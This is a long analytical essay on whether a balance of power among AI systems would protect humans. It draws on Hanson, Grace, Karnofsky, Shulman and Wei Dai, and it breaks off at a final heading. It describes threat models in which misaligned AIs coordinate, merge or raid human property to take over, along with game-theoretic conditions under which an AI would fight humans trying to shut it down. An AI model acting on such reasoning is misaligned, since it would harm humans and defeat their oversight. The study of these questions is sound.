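# Would a Balance of Power among AI Systems Protect Humans?

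## What a balance of power among AIs would and would not protect

In a balance of power, no member of a group can dominate the others, because the others would combine to stop it. Historians use the phrase mostly for states, as when a king grows strong enough to threaten all his neighbours and they form an alliance against him. Since the 1980s, some writers on advanced artificial intelligence have hoped for the same arrangement among AI systems, in which many powerful AIs have different goals and all the others resist any one that tries to seize the world.

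Pessimists reply that even if AIs maintain a balance of power, it protects only its members, and humans may not be among them. AIs could keep the peace among themselves for centuries and still do as they liked with humans. The dispute matters most for misaligned AIs, which, unlike aligned ones, do not want what humans want for themselves. Many people see a balance of power as insurance in case developers cannot tell the two apart.

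### The optimistic argument

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, gives the fullest statement of the idea that AI systems could control one another. It traces the idea to the engineer Eric Drexler, who reasoned from the way human institutions control other institutions. A better-known version dates from December 2015, when Sam Altman and Elon Musk announced the founding of OpenAI. In *Should AI Be Open?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) quotes the interview in which Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few, and Altman added that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor, just as decent people together contain criminals.

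Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI improves gradually, so no project leaps so far ahead that its system outweighs everything else.
2. Many AIs with different goals therefore exist at the same time, and their strength is of the same order.
3. A lone defector faces all the rest. (Defection is an AI's attempt to seize power or resources against the rules that the others keep.)
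4. Each AI foresees this and does better by keeping the rules, so none defects.

People usually add a conclusion that has no step of its own: humans are safe.

A balance of power depends heavily on AI improving gradually. Alexander contrasts this with a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from being as clever as a cow in January to rebuilding the solar system in February. In that case no balance would form, because nothing could counter the leading AI. A balance also depends on the AIs having different goals. If they all had the same goals, or if they merged (by replacing themselves with one system that pursues a weighted mix of their goals, or by handing it their resources), there would in effect be only one power.

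An invented example shows how the deterrent works. Ten AIs each hold 9 per cent of the world's power, and humans hold the remaining 10 per cent. An AI that defects alone could face opponents holding as much as 91 per cent. If the winner takes everything and the loser is left with nothing, an AI that cares only about its share gains on average from defecting only if its chance of winning is above 9 per cent, the share it already has for certain. Against opponents with up to about ten times its power, its chance is probably far lower, so it stays within the rules. According to Foresight Institute, this reasoning fails when one entity has grown so large that the rest of the world is not much bigger.

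Such a balance would protect each AI's existence and holdings, and it would prevent a singleton, meaning one system that dominates everything else. Much of the enthusiasm for having many AIs comes from fear of a singleton. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a blog post, lists three dangers: the centre could permanently lock in its own values, ruthless people would fight for the top position, and a single accident or deception could bring down the whole system. Foresight Institute adds a danger that arises before a singleton exists. A nuclear-armed state that believed a rival's AI was about to take over would have a reason to strike first, even if the belief were false.

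*Multipolar AI is Underrated* also acknowledges drawbacks of a world with many AIs, including the spread of tools for biological and computer attacks and a constant risk that somebody attempts a takeover. These considerations all bear on whether many powers are better than one, which is a separate question from whether humans would be among those powers.

### Karnofsky's question

The balance of power most often enters the debate as an objection to warnings about AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, considered this objection in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. His imagined objector suggests that if lots of companies and governments have AI, this will create a "balance of power" in which nobody can bring down civilisation. Karnofsky called this a reasonable answer to many horror stories about AI and new weapons, but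 he thought it wouldn't help if the AIs collectively had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate against them. "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans," he wrote.

The question is about a balance among companies and governments that use AI as equipment, but the answer is about a balance among the AIs themselves. Companies and governments are groups of humans, so humans belong to the first balance from the start, as they do to the one between nuclear states. Alexander had the same complaint about the 2015 interview, where everyone discussed who would "use" a superhuman intelligence as if it were a microwave oven. He thinks Altman's and Musk's hope makes most sense if AI progresses slowly and stays easy to control. Step 3, however, is about AIs that act on their own goals, the kind that worry the pessimists.

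Karnofsky also gave a reason to think that numbers could favour AIs over humans. He supposed that an AI of roughly human ability arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, the computation used for training would run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. So the computers that trained the system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, a workforce equal to 5 to 10 per cent of all working-age people, before the copies had earned any money to pay for more. He kept the assumptions deliberately simple and offered them as an illustration.

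His post assumes that AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity and asks only whether they would win. It leaves open whether AIs with different goals would join forces. A reply in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Cold Takes says the answer is unclear, but that the chance is at least reasonably high if developers build all the AIs by very similar processes, because the AIs would then probably be more like one another than like humans.

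### The missing premise

Suppose the ten AIs with 9 per cent each agree to take the humans' 10 per cent and share it equally. Together they outmatch the humans 90 to 10, and each AI ends with 10 per cent of the world. No AI has attacked another or gained on another. Every step of the optimistic argument remains true, because AI improved gradually, the AIs have different goals, and a lone defector would still face all the rest, yet the humans have lost everything. Even if one AI robs the humans by itself, the other nine will step in only if they regard robbing humans as defection, and none of the four steps establishes that they do.

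Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post responding to *Gaming the Future*, argues that AIs might deal with one another under checks and balances, yet act towards humans like an unchecked government that has little need for its citizens. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with the range of a human mind.) The post notes that chimpanzees gain little from a better balance of power among humans.

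The United States Constitution, which Foresight Institute uses as its model, shows the same gap. Its framers set the branches of government against each other so that none could become a tyrant, but those branches were staffed by citizens and answered to voters. The chapter paraphrases James Madison's warning that men are not angels. In the same essay, *Federalist* No. 51, Madison wrote that dependence on the people was the primary control on government, and he called the checks between the branches "auxiliary precautions". A balance of power among AIs provides such checks, but something else would have to make the AIs depend on humans.

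So "no AI can dominate the other AIs" does not yield "humans keep power" without a further premise. The literature offers four candidates.

The AIs' law might cover humans too. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued for one law shared by humans and machines. This would require the enforcing majority to punish expropriation when the victim is human. The enforcing majority is the agents who together hold most of the power and are committed to punishing lawbreakers, and expropriation is taking someone's property or resources without consent or payment. Humans would not be covered if everyone expected the law's protection to stop at a dividing line, an obvious boundary such as the one between humans and AIs. The law would also have to reach the harms that matter to humans. Bayesian Investor gives the example of waste heat, which computers give off whatever they do. A large enough population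 of AIs could warm the Earth until biological life struggled to survive, and a law against theft might not prohibit that.

Humans might also be able to tip the balance. A swing member, whose support decides which coalition wins, can be weak. In a comment under *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a reader imagines two AIs in conflict, both far too powerful for humans to defeat, where human help still decides which one wins. This requires the AIs to be in real conflict and closely matched. If they hold 48 and 46 per cent of the power and humans hold 6, both must seek human support, but if they hold 60 and 34, neither needs to.

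Humans may also have something that the AIs want to trade for. Foresight Institute relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything still gains by specialising and trading for the rest. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from surgery. The chapter suggests that human minds are built so differently from AIs that they could contribute something to the AIs' goals even after AIs surpass them at every task. This argument requires that the AIs gain more by trading with humans than by seizing what humans have or replacing them.

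Finally, at least one AI might be on the humans' side. The same comment under *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that having more leading AIs raises both the chance that at least one is well aligned and the chance that at least one is badly aligned. If each of five AIs had an independent one-in-five chance of being aligned, the chance of at least one aligned AI would be about 67 per cent, and the chance of at least one misaligned AI would be above 99.9 per cent. These figures depend on the chances being independent. If all five developers make the same mistake, five AIs are no better than one. The aligned AI must also be strong enough for the others to count it as a member.

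### Power, welfare and four outcomes

Safety here can mean protecting human power, which is the ability of humans to decide how the world is run, or human welfare, which is how well they live. A pensioner who has retired to a country where she is not a citizen may have welfare without power. Her pension arrives each month, the hospital treats her, and the police would look for anyone who burgled her flat. She lives well, perhaps better than most voters around her, but she has no vote, so her welfare depends on what other people keep choosing. If parliament decided to close the hospital or take half her pension in tax, she could object but would have no part in the decision.

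Humans under a balance of AIs could end in her position, or in a better or a worse one. Four outcomes cover the range.

| Outcome | Who decides how the world is run | What human welfare rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Humans govern | Humans, perhaps with AIs advising and working for them | Their own ability to change the rules |
| Humans are protected but do not govern | AIs | Rights that the AIs enforce on humans' behalf |
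| Humans are tolerated without rights | AIs | The AIs' convenience, habit or indifference |
| Humans are removed | AIs | Nothing: humans are dead, or confined where they cannot matter |

The pensioner belongs in the second row. House cats, Bayesian Investor's example of cooperation between unequals, come close to the third. Cats have been very successful at getting humans to feed them and pay for their medical care, but humans also cooperate to have them spayed, and cats cannot influence that policy. Karnofsky's term "defeat" covers cases where AIs have killed, enslaved or forcibly contained people, so it applies to the last two rows. By his definition, humans would not be defeated if they lived in comfort with rights that AIs enforced, even though AIs would rule.

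The four premises lead to different protections. A law that covers humans gives them the pensioner's security, but it does not by itself give them a say in later laws. Humans who can tip the balance between rival AIs could bargain for a share in government for as long as the rivals stay evenly matched. Trade gives the AIs a reason to keep humans alive and productive, with or without rights. An aligned AI would want humans to govern if humans want to, but it would need the other AIs to agree.

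## From 2009: one law for humans and machines

In 2009 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, compared living with future machines to moving to a new country. Someone who had to leave her own country would want a place that paid for her skills, sold what she needed cheaply and kept thieves and murderers in check. She would hardly look for a nation of feeble people, or compare how nations answered a survey about values. Hanson thought people were asking for the wrong things in machines. Most of his undergraduates wanted robots that were weak, short-lived, easy to kill and without values of their own, while the experts he met at a workshop on advanced AI would accept powerful robots, provided the robots had the right values.

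Someone choosing a country to retire to cares less about wages, because she no longer sells her skills, but she still wants low prices and safety. In Hanson's analogy, humans are like the worker at first, while machines are not vastly more capable than they are, and do best among able neighbours they can trade with. Later, when machines far surpass them, humans have little left to sell and live on what they own, like the retiree.

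Retirees depend on the law to protect their property. Hanson's condition was therefore that the machines keep the peace with humans under the same law they use to keep the peace among themselves. If they do, he thought, humans need not care much what the machines want, and even a small share of an enormous economy would pay for a comfortable retirement.

The argument depends on humans and machines sharing the same law, because machines could repeal a special law for humans without weakening their own rights. If a single body of property and contract law protects both a human's pension and a machine's factory, a machine that attacks the pension weakens its own claim to the factory. This doesn't require machines to have any built-in respect for law. One commenter on Hanson's blog explained that the sanctions come from outside each AI, presumably from other AIs, which face sanctions themselves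 if they fail to punish violators.

### Why nobody robs the retirees

Many of Hanson's readers asked why the machines would not exterminate everyone. He answered the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, starting from an essay he had written in 1994 about uploads, which are software copies of human minds. In the essay he asked what would happen if short people revolted one night and killed all the tall people. He wrote that they might well win, but the blond people might be next, nobody knows where the killing would end, and some of the short people's best friends are tall. He observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters.

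Everyone outside a small group could always agree to rob or kill its members. Modern societies could do this to their retirees and save the cost of supporting them. Hanson gave several reasons why they don't. Organising such an attack takes a lot of resources, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. The first attack also makes the next one easier to organise, so everyone has reason to worry about a second. Victims who live among their attackers hear of the plan early, and can retaliate against the people who proposed it or "suggest other groups to eat instead". Removing them would also harm everyone who deals with them.

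His practical advice in 1994 was to let uploads live and work among ordinary people and to lend and sell through the same institutions. He warned against banishing them to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as software that somebody owns.

Hanson widened the argument in 2010, in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had written that a powerful AI could bring disaster by human standards even if it was merely neutral about human existence. Hanson thought the worries about robots came down to three familiar worries about foreigners. People fear strangers, being outbid by richer outsiders, and war and theft. He dismissed the first as a leftover from ancestors who had no way to keep peace with people they didn't know. Modern trade, contracts and treaties work between people who share few values, because they rely on commitments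 and monitoring.

He took the fear of being outbid more seriously and illustrated it with horses, most of which could not earn enough to live on once cars replaced them. His answer was that modest savings now, together with secure property rights later, could support many human descendants. Humans would be better placed than horses, which owned nothing and so had no savings, only as long as the machines respected human property. The answer to the second fear therefore depends on the answer to the third.

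In a later post on Chalmers's paper, *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposed that courts strictly enforce retirement and bequest contracts, under which an older generation saves for its old age and pays a younger one to preserve its loyalties. He argued that if such contracts became an ordinary part of legal practice, later generations would hesitate to break them, because so much else in their economy would also depend on contracts. He conceded that this was "not guaranteed to work in all possible scenarios", but he thought it far more practical than Chalmers's ideal of proving that an AI and all its successors would always have benign values.

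A blog post in support of Hanson added a reason to prefer law that still seems sound today. People can check whether someone has kept a simple rule much more easily than whether he has good values. Regulators, for example, check whether a firm gave its workers proper breaks, not whether its policy on breaks was the best one by some agreed standard of human good. The less predictable an agent is, the more important this is. The post made an exception for a single AI that takes control of everything almost at once, because nobody would be left to enforce rules against it and only its values would matter.

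### What the readers objected

The commenters under *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* attacked the comparison with retirees from several sides. One disputed Hanson's claim that the intended victims would hear of a plan early. If uploads think and coordinate several thousand times faster than people with biological brains, the plan will be under way before those people hear of it. At 3,000 times human speed, one hour gives the conspirators the equivalent of 125 days of discussion. This is a strong objection to the claim about early warning, but it doesn't refute Hanson's argument that other AIs could still oppose the plan if they expected to be next, since they would hear of it at the same speed as the conspirators.

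A harder problem is that sympathy, as well as law, protects some groups. One commenter pointed out that voters care about their own sick and elderly relatives and feel some compassion for strangers. The idle rich are protected in other ways, by lobbying and a widespread belief that parents may provide for their children, yet most democracies still tax them heavily. Another participant had remarked that women and men are so different, and so mixed together, that nobody could conceive of one sex exterminating the other. Someone replied that each sex has deep biological drives to value members of the other. Each of these groups is safe for at least two reasons, so its safety doesn't show how much the law contributes. Only the law would restrain an AI that lacked the relevant sympathies.

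Readers also disputed Hanson's view of history. Several thought it bizarre to call extermination rare, and one mentioned Rwanda, where the killers coordinated easily. Another reader supported Hanson with figures from the Correlates of War database, counting about two new wars a year, most of which last for days or weeks. Governments may have killed about 250 million of their own people and others in the twentieth century, but violence of all kinds still caused far fewer deaths than illness. He also cited research by the political scientist R. J. Rummel that found far less such killing under democracies, and took this as support for integration.

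These figures describe the risk to an average person in an average year. They are less reassuring about a species because, as a critic in the same thread observed, humans have to be exterminated only once. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extermination each year becomes about 63 per cent over a thousand years. Hanson's law would have to hold for as long as humans depend on it.

### When an AI would rather cooperate

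Hanson's readers were arguing about whether an attack would succeed, which is a slightly different question from whether an AI would want to attempt one. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, had argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would tend to do certain things unless their designers counteracted these tendencies, including improving themselves and acting like rational economic agents. Later writers often cite two other tendencies, protecting oneself and acquiring resources, as the reason that an AI with a harmless-looking goal might come into conflict with humans.

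Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this applied much less to AIs of intermediate strength. As Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued, an AI that might defeat humanity but cannot be confident of doing so has less chance of winning and, for that very reason, less motive to fight. It compares what it expects from cooperation with what it would get from successful aggression and from failure. The comparison can be written as an inequality. Let *C* be the value of cooperating, *S* the value of winning, *F* the value of losing and *p* the chance of winning. The AI attacks if

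*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *C*.

A lone defector under a balance of power makes the same comparison, with its present share as *C*. Raising *C* deters it. For example, if winning is worth 100, losing 0 and cooperating 95, it will attack only if its chance of winning is above 95 per cent. Shulman therefore suggested that if nobody can build robustly safe AIs, people could still build ones whose demands are easy to satisfy. They could also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what the AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

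The proposal is compatible with Hanson's, because a law under which AIs can own property and prosper raises *C*. But it gives no protection against an AI that is nearly certain to win and wants more than cooperation can offer. An AI that wants as much as possible of everything is hard to satisfy with a small share of resources.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) makes the same comparison in a formal game. A human chooses whether to trust an AGI or pre-empt it by shutting it down, while the AGI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. The outcome depends on the AGI's confrontation incentive, which is the value it expects from confrontation minus the value it expects without it. If the incentive is negative, trust and cooperation can form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. If the incentive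 is zero or positive, the human expects betrayal and pre-empts, and no stable peaceful equilibrium exists.

That game has two players and no third party who might take a side. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds competitors. It considers a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence that can either trade with humans or steal from them, and gradually weakens the humans' position. If humans can move between competing superintelligences, one that steals too much drives them away and loses future income. If they are trapped, the superintelligence takes some of what they produce but not all. Humans can also threaten to produce only what they need for subsistence, which makes stealing unprofitable.

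In this model nobody enforces anything, and the thief holds back because it benefits from the victim's work. That could describe Hanson's first period, while humans still have skills to sell. In his second period, humans have property but produce little that machines need. Threatening to stop work would not deter a machine from taking the property, so humans would need a third party to protect them.

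### The enforcing majority

Katja Grace, a blogger who later became known for her research on AI forecasting, at first found Hanson's view unlikely. She expected law to protect humans while AIs were about as clever as humans, but not once AIs were far more powerful. She then partly changed her mind and worked out a more detailed argument than Hanson's.

Grace began with the simple argument for expecting AIs to rob or kill humans. A powerful creature seems to gain by robbing a person whenever the property, minus the cost of stealing it, is worth more than anything the person might produce with it. Once an AI can replace a human cheaply and use the same resources better, the human is worth more dead than alive. She noticed that this argument considers one AI dealing with one person and assumes that the result also holds for many of each.

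When there are many agents, none stronger than the rest combined, and no law, whichever coalition is strongest at the moment dominates. Coalitions rob the weak, break up and re-form, and the fighting harms everyone. Law can prevent this if the members of a very large group, Grace's enforcing majority, commit in advance to side with whoever is under attack. A strong agent that tries to dominate a weak one then faces a stronger opponent. The law can protect humans despite their weakness, as long as the powerful agents who uphold it are willing to defend them.

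She used "law" to mean only this arrangement for preventing domination. If politicians made it legal to steal from people of one nationality, she would say that the statute violated the law and that its supporters were trying to defect from the enforcing majority.

Two things keep the arrangement stable, and neither depends on human nature. The first is the danger of organising a revolt. An agent who wants the majority to turn on some group must win over enough powerful members without word reaching anyone who would punish the attempt. The members it approaches have reason to ignore or expose the plotter, since the majority may punish them for failing to report it. The risk of discovery grows as more members join.

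The second is each conspirator's own prospects after a success. Those who rob a minority belong to a smaller group than before, and that group has now shown that it robs minorities. Anyone who proposes another robbery can point to the first, so others will expect a new one to get more support, and more of them will join. Many of the first robbers should therefore expect some chance of being among the next victims. Some may be confident that they will always be on the winning side, but a majority is harder to assemble as long as others are not. This works even on an AI that feels no fear, as long as it estimates its own risk reasonably well.

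Grace then looked for causes of today's stability that might not apply to machines, the most obvious being compassion. She suspected that most people would decline to rob a powerless minority even if they knew that everything would go back to normal afterwards. To see how well law works without compassion, she suggested looking at groups whom most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Majorities sometimes treat these groups terribly, though she thought they usually treat them much better than they would without law. She admitted that she had not studied this closely, and it is a weak point in the argument, because such groups have often lost their property and sometimes their lives in countries whose courts kept working normally for everyone else.

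Conformity might also matter. People who go along with the majority help keep any existing order in place, but they also make it collapse faster once enough others have changed sides. Grace could not tell whether advanced machines would conform more or less than humans, though she suggested that agents have more reason to copy one another as their judgement improves.

She argues that greater inequality of power is not dangerous in itself. An agent stronger than everyone else combined can ignore the law, and three agents who together match the rest could organise a takeover far more easily than millions of people could. But if there are many very powerful AIs, the balance of power among them is much like that among millions of roughly equal people now. Humans can be weak bystanders in that society and still be safe, as long as it is hard for the powerful to organise against them.

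### The dividing line

The argument so far assumes that an AI does not know where the robbing will stop, but a clear boundary between humans and AIs would remove that uncertainty. Grace described the danger in terms of a Schelling point, a choice on which people converge without discussion because each expects the others to pick it. For example, two strangers who must meet in a city but have not agreed where will tend to go to the main station. If everyone regards the boundary between humans and AIs as the natural place for the law's protection to end, an AI that proposes to rob humans has less need to recruit in secret, because each AI expects the others to support the robbery, or at least not to punish it.

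The boundary weakens the second safeguard too. An AI on the winning side can regard a robbery that followed an obvious line as a special case. If no other division in society is as clear, nobody has much reason to expect a second robbery.

Applying the same law to everyone, as Hanson insists, does not remove this difficulty. Machines could share a common law with humans for centuries and then exclude humans in one step, if all the machines expected that no one else would be excluded afterward. Later critics argued that AIs could keep property law among themselves and leave humans out. Others compared AIs to colonial powers, which kept agreements with each other while seizing other peoples' land.

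Grace's remedy was to blur the boundary between humans and machines. Humans might be better off among a vast range of different machines, including mixtures of human and machine, because no single boundary would stand out. Trade and friendship between individual humans and AIs would help by making it less obvious who would side with whom. She thought it would be terrible to give humans and AIs different laws from the beginning, or separate legal systems, as though they were foreign nations. Hanson's two priorities in *Seek Peace, Not Values* are similar. He wanted "them" and "us" to live mixed together, so that many alliances would contain both, and he wanted the institutions that keep the peace to treat both alike wherever possible.

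Much of this advice conflicts with current practice. The law treats AI systems as software that companies own, the status Hanson warned in 1994 against giving to uploads. AI systems cannot own property or sue, as humans can. Blurring the line between humans and AIs would mean giving AIs some of these rights, and humans may have other reasons to refuse. A mixed population would also take time to develop, and the line will be easy to see if a few companies make nearly all the powerful AIs by similar methods.

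### A raid in numbers

An invented example shows how much the line could matter. Twenty AIs hold 4.5 units of wealth each, and humans together hold 10, for a total of 100. For simplicity, an agent's strength equals its wealth. The AIs consider seizing everything the humans own and dividing it equally. Each AI would receive 0.5 units and lose 0.1 in the fighting, a net gain of 0.4.

Against that, each AI has to consider its own future. If the raid sets a precedent and the AI later becomes a victim, it loses the 4.5 units with which it started. Write *q* for the increase in that risk. The raid pays if

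0.4 > 4.5 × *q*,

or in other words if *q* is below 0.089, about 9 percentage points. If the later raiders also take the AI's profit from the first raid, it has 4.9 units to lose and the limit falls to about 8 points. The figure covers all the time the AI cares about and not a single year. An extra risk of 1 per cent a year would use up the whole margin within ten years.

The dividing line matters because it affects *q*. Suppose first that no dividing line stands out, because human holdings are mixed with those of AIs and various hybrids. Each AI expects that a raid would make a second one 50 percentage points more likely, and that the second would hit five of the twenty AIs, though nobody can say which. An AI's own risk would therefore rise by a quarter of 50, or 12.5 points. Its expected loss of about 0.56 units is more than the gain of 0.4, so it votes against the raid even if it doesn't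 care about human welfare.

Now suppose that everyone sees a sharp boundary between humans and AIs and expects the robbing to stop at that boundary. A second raid becomes only 8 percentage points more likely. Each AI's risk rises by 2 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.09 units, and the raid is worth 0.31 units to every AI. The number of AIs, their goals and their strength are all unchanged.

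| Case | Net gain from the raid itself | Rise in an AI's own risk | Expected loss from the precedent | Result for each AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans hold 10, no clear line | 0.40 | 12.5 points | 0.56 | −0.16 |
| Humans hold 10, clear line | 0.40 | 2 points | 0.09 | +0.31 |
| Humans hold 1, clear line, no risk at all | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

In the last row humans hold only 1 unit. Each AI's share of the proceeds is then 0.05 units, half of what the raid costs it, so the raid is unprofitable even if no AI expects any consequences. With these costs, humans must own more than 2 units for a raid to be profitable. This gives a numerical example of Hanson's remark about the expense of organising an attack, and it suggests that the poorer humans become relative to the machines, the safer they are from this kind of theft.

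This protection is weaker than it looks, however, because the cost of a raid might fall as humans grow weaker. If it dropped from 0.1 to 0.04 units for each AI, robbing humans of a single unit would be profitable again. Humans may also be in the way of something worth far more than what they own. In a comment under *Chalmers Reply #2*, a reader imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. Ten billion humans could not outvote them. The AIs would pay for the oxygen of everyone already alive and charge newcomers the market price. The reader added that hyperinflation would wipe out inherited wealth and leave humans with only what they could earn.

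Grace's definition of law would cover some of these cases, since a statute designed to strip one group of its property counts as an attack on that group. The oxygen vote is harder. It applies to everyone equally and compensates the living, and only the identity of the losers shows that anything is wrong. A majority committed to punishing theft might not regard the vote as theft.

### Who would be next, and who would tell

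The calculation treats all twenty AIs as alike, but Grace's reasoning implies that divisions among the AIs can help humans. Suppose one company built eleven of them and another built nine. The nine have good reason to dislike a rule that lets a larger group rob a smaller one at an obvious boundary, because the next such boundary is between the two companies' AIs, and they would be the smaller group. If the nine side with the humans, together they hold 50.5 units against the eleven's 49.5, so the humans' support decides the outcome. With a split of fourteen to six, the six and the humans together would have been too weak to stop the raid.

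So humans benefit when the AIs have to worry about divisions among themselves. Humans lose this protection if the AIs merge, or if AIs from different companies come to see their shared difference from humans as more important than any difference among the AIs.

The same example can include the danger of organising a revolt. The AI that first proposes the raid holds 4.5 units and needs eleven partners, since twelve AIs are the smallest number with more than half of all the power. Suppose that one AI in a hundred is honest and would report the plot, and that the majority punishes a plotter by taking everything it has. Approaching eleven AIs then carries a risk of about 10 per cent. A gain of 0.4 units justifies a risk of only 9 per cent, so the proposer would be deterred even if it expected no danger from the precedent.

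That result depends on the AIs deciding separately. Another paper by Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), considered software emulations of human brains, which their owners could copy cheaply. He argued that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such superorganisms could coordinate internally far better than human organisations do. He thought this might help solve global coordination problems, but also increased the risk that superorganisms would override human values.

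If the twenty AIs are really four groups of five copies, and each group decides as one, three groups make a majority, so the proposer has to approach only two others. At the same 1 per cent chance of exposure per approach, its risk drops from about 10 per cent to 2, and the raid becomes worth proposing. Counting twenty AIs would overstate how many independent parties stood between humans and a raid. Hanson and Grace both assumed that conspiracies among machines would be roughly as hard to form and as easy to betray as conspiracies among people.

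## 2019 to 2022: agreements that only AIs can make

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, argued in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that AIs will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, for example by merging. If so, he thought, Hanson's plan of carrying human law into the age of AI would probably fail. Hanson expected machines to need law to keep the peace among themselves, and he expected the same law to protect humans. AIs that had merged would have no disputes with one another to settle, so they would not need that law.

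### Merging instead of trading

Dai (2008) had already worked out the idea on a mailing list, in *trade or merge?*, which began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they must bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs, but the new company must always bear the cost of keeping its managers and staff working for the owners instead of for themselves, which economists call an agency cost.

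Two AIs might be able to make a binding agreement by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of theirs and giving it all their information and property. They would need to check only once, while building the new AI, that it will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. An existing AI might show its partner one program and run another, but both partners can watch a new AI from the beginning.

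A participant in an online discussion described the procedure in four steps. The AIs bargain over the design, build the joint AI in a place that both can monitor, transfer their resources to it gradually, and shut themselves down. Neither has to prove that it is trustworthy, because they can arrange the transfer so that any cheating helps the other side.

Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton. Minds that cannot merge might instead rewrite their own goals to match, with a trusted third party confirming that each has done so. He noted that this process might stop at two groups, because no third party would remain to verify a deal between them. Humans might still tip the balance between two groups, but they would have no rival to support against a singleton.

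His 2019 post also has a consequence for AIs on the humans' side if they are corrigible, meaning that they let humans shut them down or change how they work. A corrigible AI could hardly merge with one that refuses human control, because the joint AI would have to either accept or reject that control. If merging makes AIs stronger, the corrigible ones would fall behind.

### What the joint AI would want

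One reader replied that people often fail to cooperate because they cannot agree on how to divide the gains, and that AIs would face the same obstacle. Dai thought enforcement was usually the bigger problem. He imagined a country A that would conquer country B with 90 per cent probability, in a war costing each side a trillion dollars. Both would save money by rolling a ten-sided die that gave A the same odds. But if B won the roll, A could invade anyway, so B's chance of ending up under A's rule would rise from 90 to 99 per cent. B could instead surrender in exchange for compensation, but A could take the compensation back once it ruled B.

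Humans dealing with far stronger AIs would be in B's position, and a conqueror can take back compensation like the savings of Hanson's retirees. Two AIs that merge avoid this problem because the originals shut down, so neither remains to break the deal.

An invented example shows how they might settle the weights. Two AIs both want control of resources worth 100 units. The stronger would win a fight with 70 per cent probability, and the fight would destroy 20 units. The stronger AI can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 units from fighting, and the weaker 0.3 × 80 = 24. Merging would save the 20 units lost in a fight. If they split this saving equally, 66 units go to the stronger AI's goal and 34 to the weaker AI's. Any division that gives the stronger between 56 and 76 units leaves both better off than fighting, so an equal split of the saving is only one possible agreement.

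Now suppose that human support would raise the weaker AI's chance of winning from 30 to 40 per cent. The weaker AI could then expect 32 units from fighting and the stronger AI 48, so the same bargain would give the stronger AI 58 units and the weaker one 42. Human support is therefore worth 8 units to the weaker AI even if nobody fights, and the stronger AI would give up as many as 8 to keep humans neutral. Humans could trade their support for a share of the future. But they would have to make the trade before the merger, and they would receive most of what they were promised afterwards, from a joint AI that no longer needed them. Their share would be safe only if it were part of the joint AI's goals, and humans would have to trust somebody's word that it was.

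Turning shares into weights is harder than the example suggests. If each AI values resources in proportion to their quantity, a joint AI with weights of 66 and 34 will spend everything on the stronger AI's goal, because each unit counts for almost twice as much there. The two could instead use a lottery that gives the stronger AI's goal a 66 per cent chance of being the only one pursued. A commenter under Dai's post noted a related problem: one goal might turn out to be much easier to achieve, so that the joint AI ignores the other. Chance events might decide which goal is easier, so the AIs could not correct for this in advance. The AIs might also disagree about the facts. Another reader pointed to work by the mathematician Andrew Critch, who found that agents with different beliefs would in effect bet their shares, so the joint AI would come to favour whichever had predicted better.

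### Why merging might fail

The most basic objection was that AIs may not have explicit goals to average. Today's AIs are neural networks, and whatever goals they have are spread across a vast number of numerical settings. Dai replied that AIs would not need to write their goals down, because they could isolate the parts of their networks that encode the goals and build a joint AI that optimises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He expected AIs that could not do this to lose out to equally intelligent ones that could.

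The same critic pointed out that human bodies make promises easier to enforce, since it is hard for a person to hide from the government. A program that can copy itself anywhere in the world might break an agreement and disappear. This is a serious problem for AIs that trade, but less so for AIs that merge, because both sides give up their resources and a hidden copy that survived the shutdown would have to start again with almost nothing.

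AIs may also differ from one another far more than humans do, in both their goals and their ways of thinking, which could make it hard for them to predict one another. The difficulty depends on how people build them. AIs from a few companies that use similar methods would probably understand one another better than they would understand an AI built with very different methods.

Dai argued more generally that designers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution did, that some of these will be much better at coordinating, and that competition will favour them. A critic answered that evolution often rewards organisms that benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating themselves. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual. The critic still expected AIs to become better at cooperating, but gradually, because most technologies had not interrupted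 the centuries-long trends in how people settle conflicts.

AIs might also fail to agree at all. Stefan Torges of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflicts involving AI, thought that such a failure could be catastrophic. Torges (2021) argued in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that bargaining might break down even between AIs that were each successfully aligned. Even if AIs were too divided to combine against humans, conflict between them could still harm humans.

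### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

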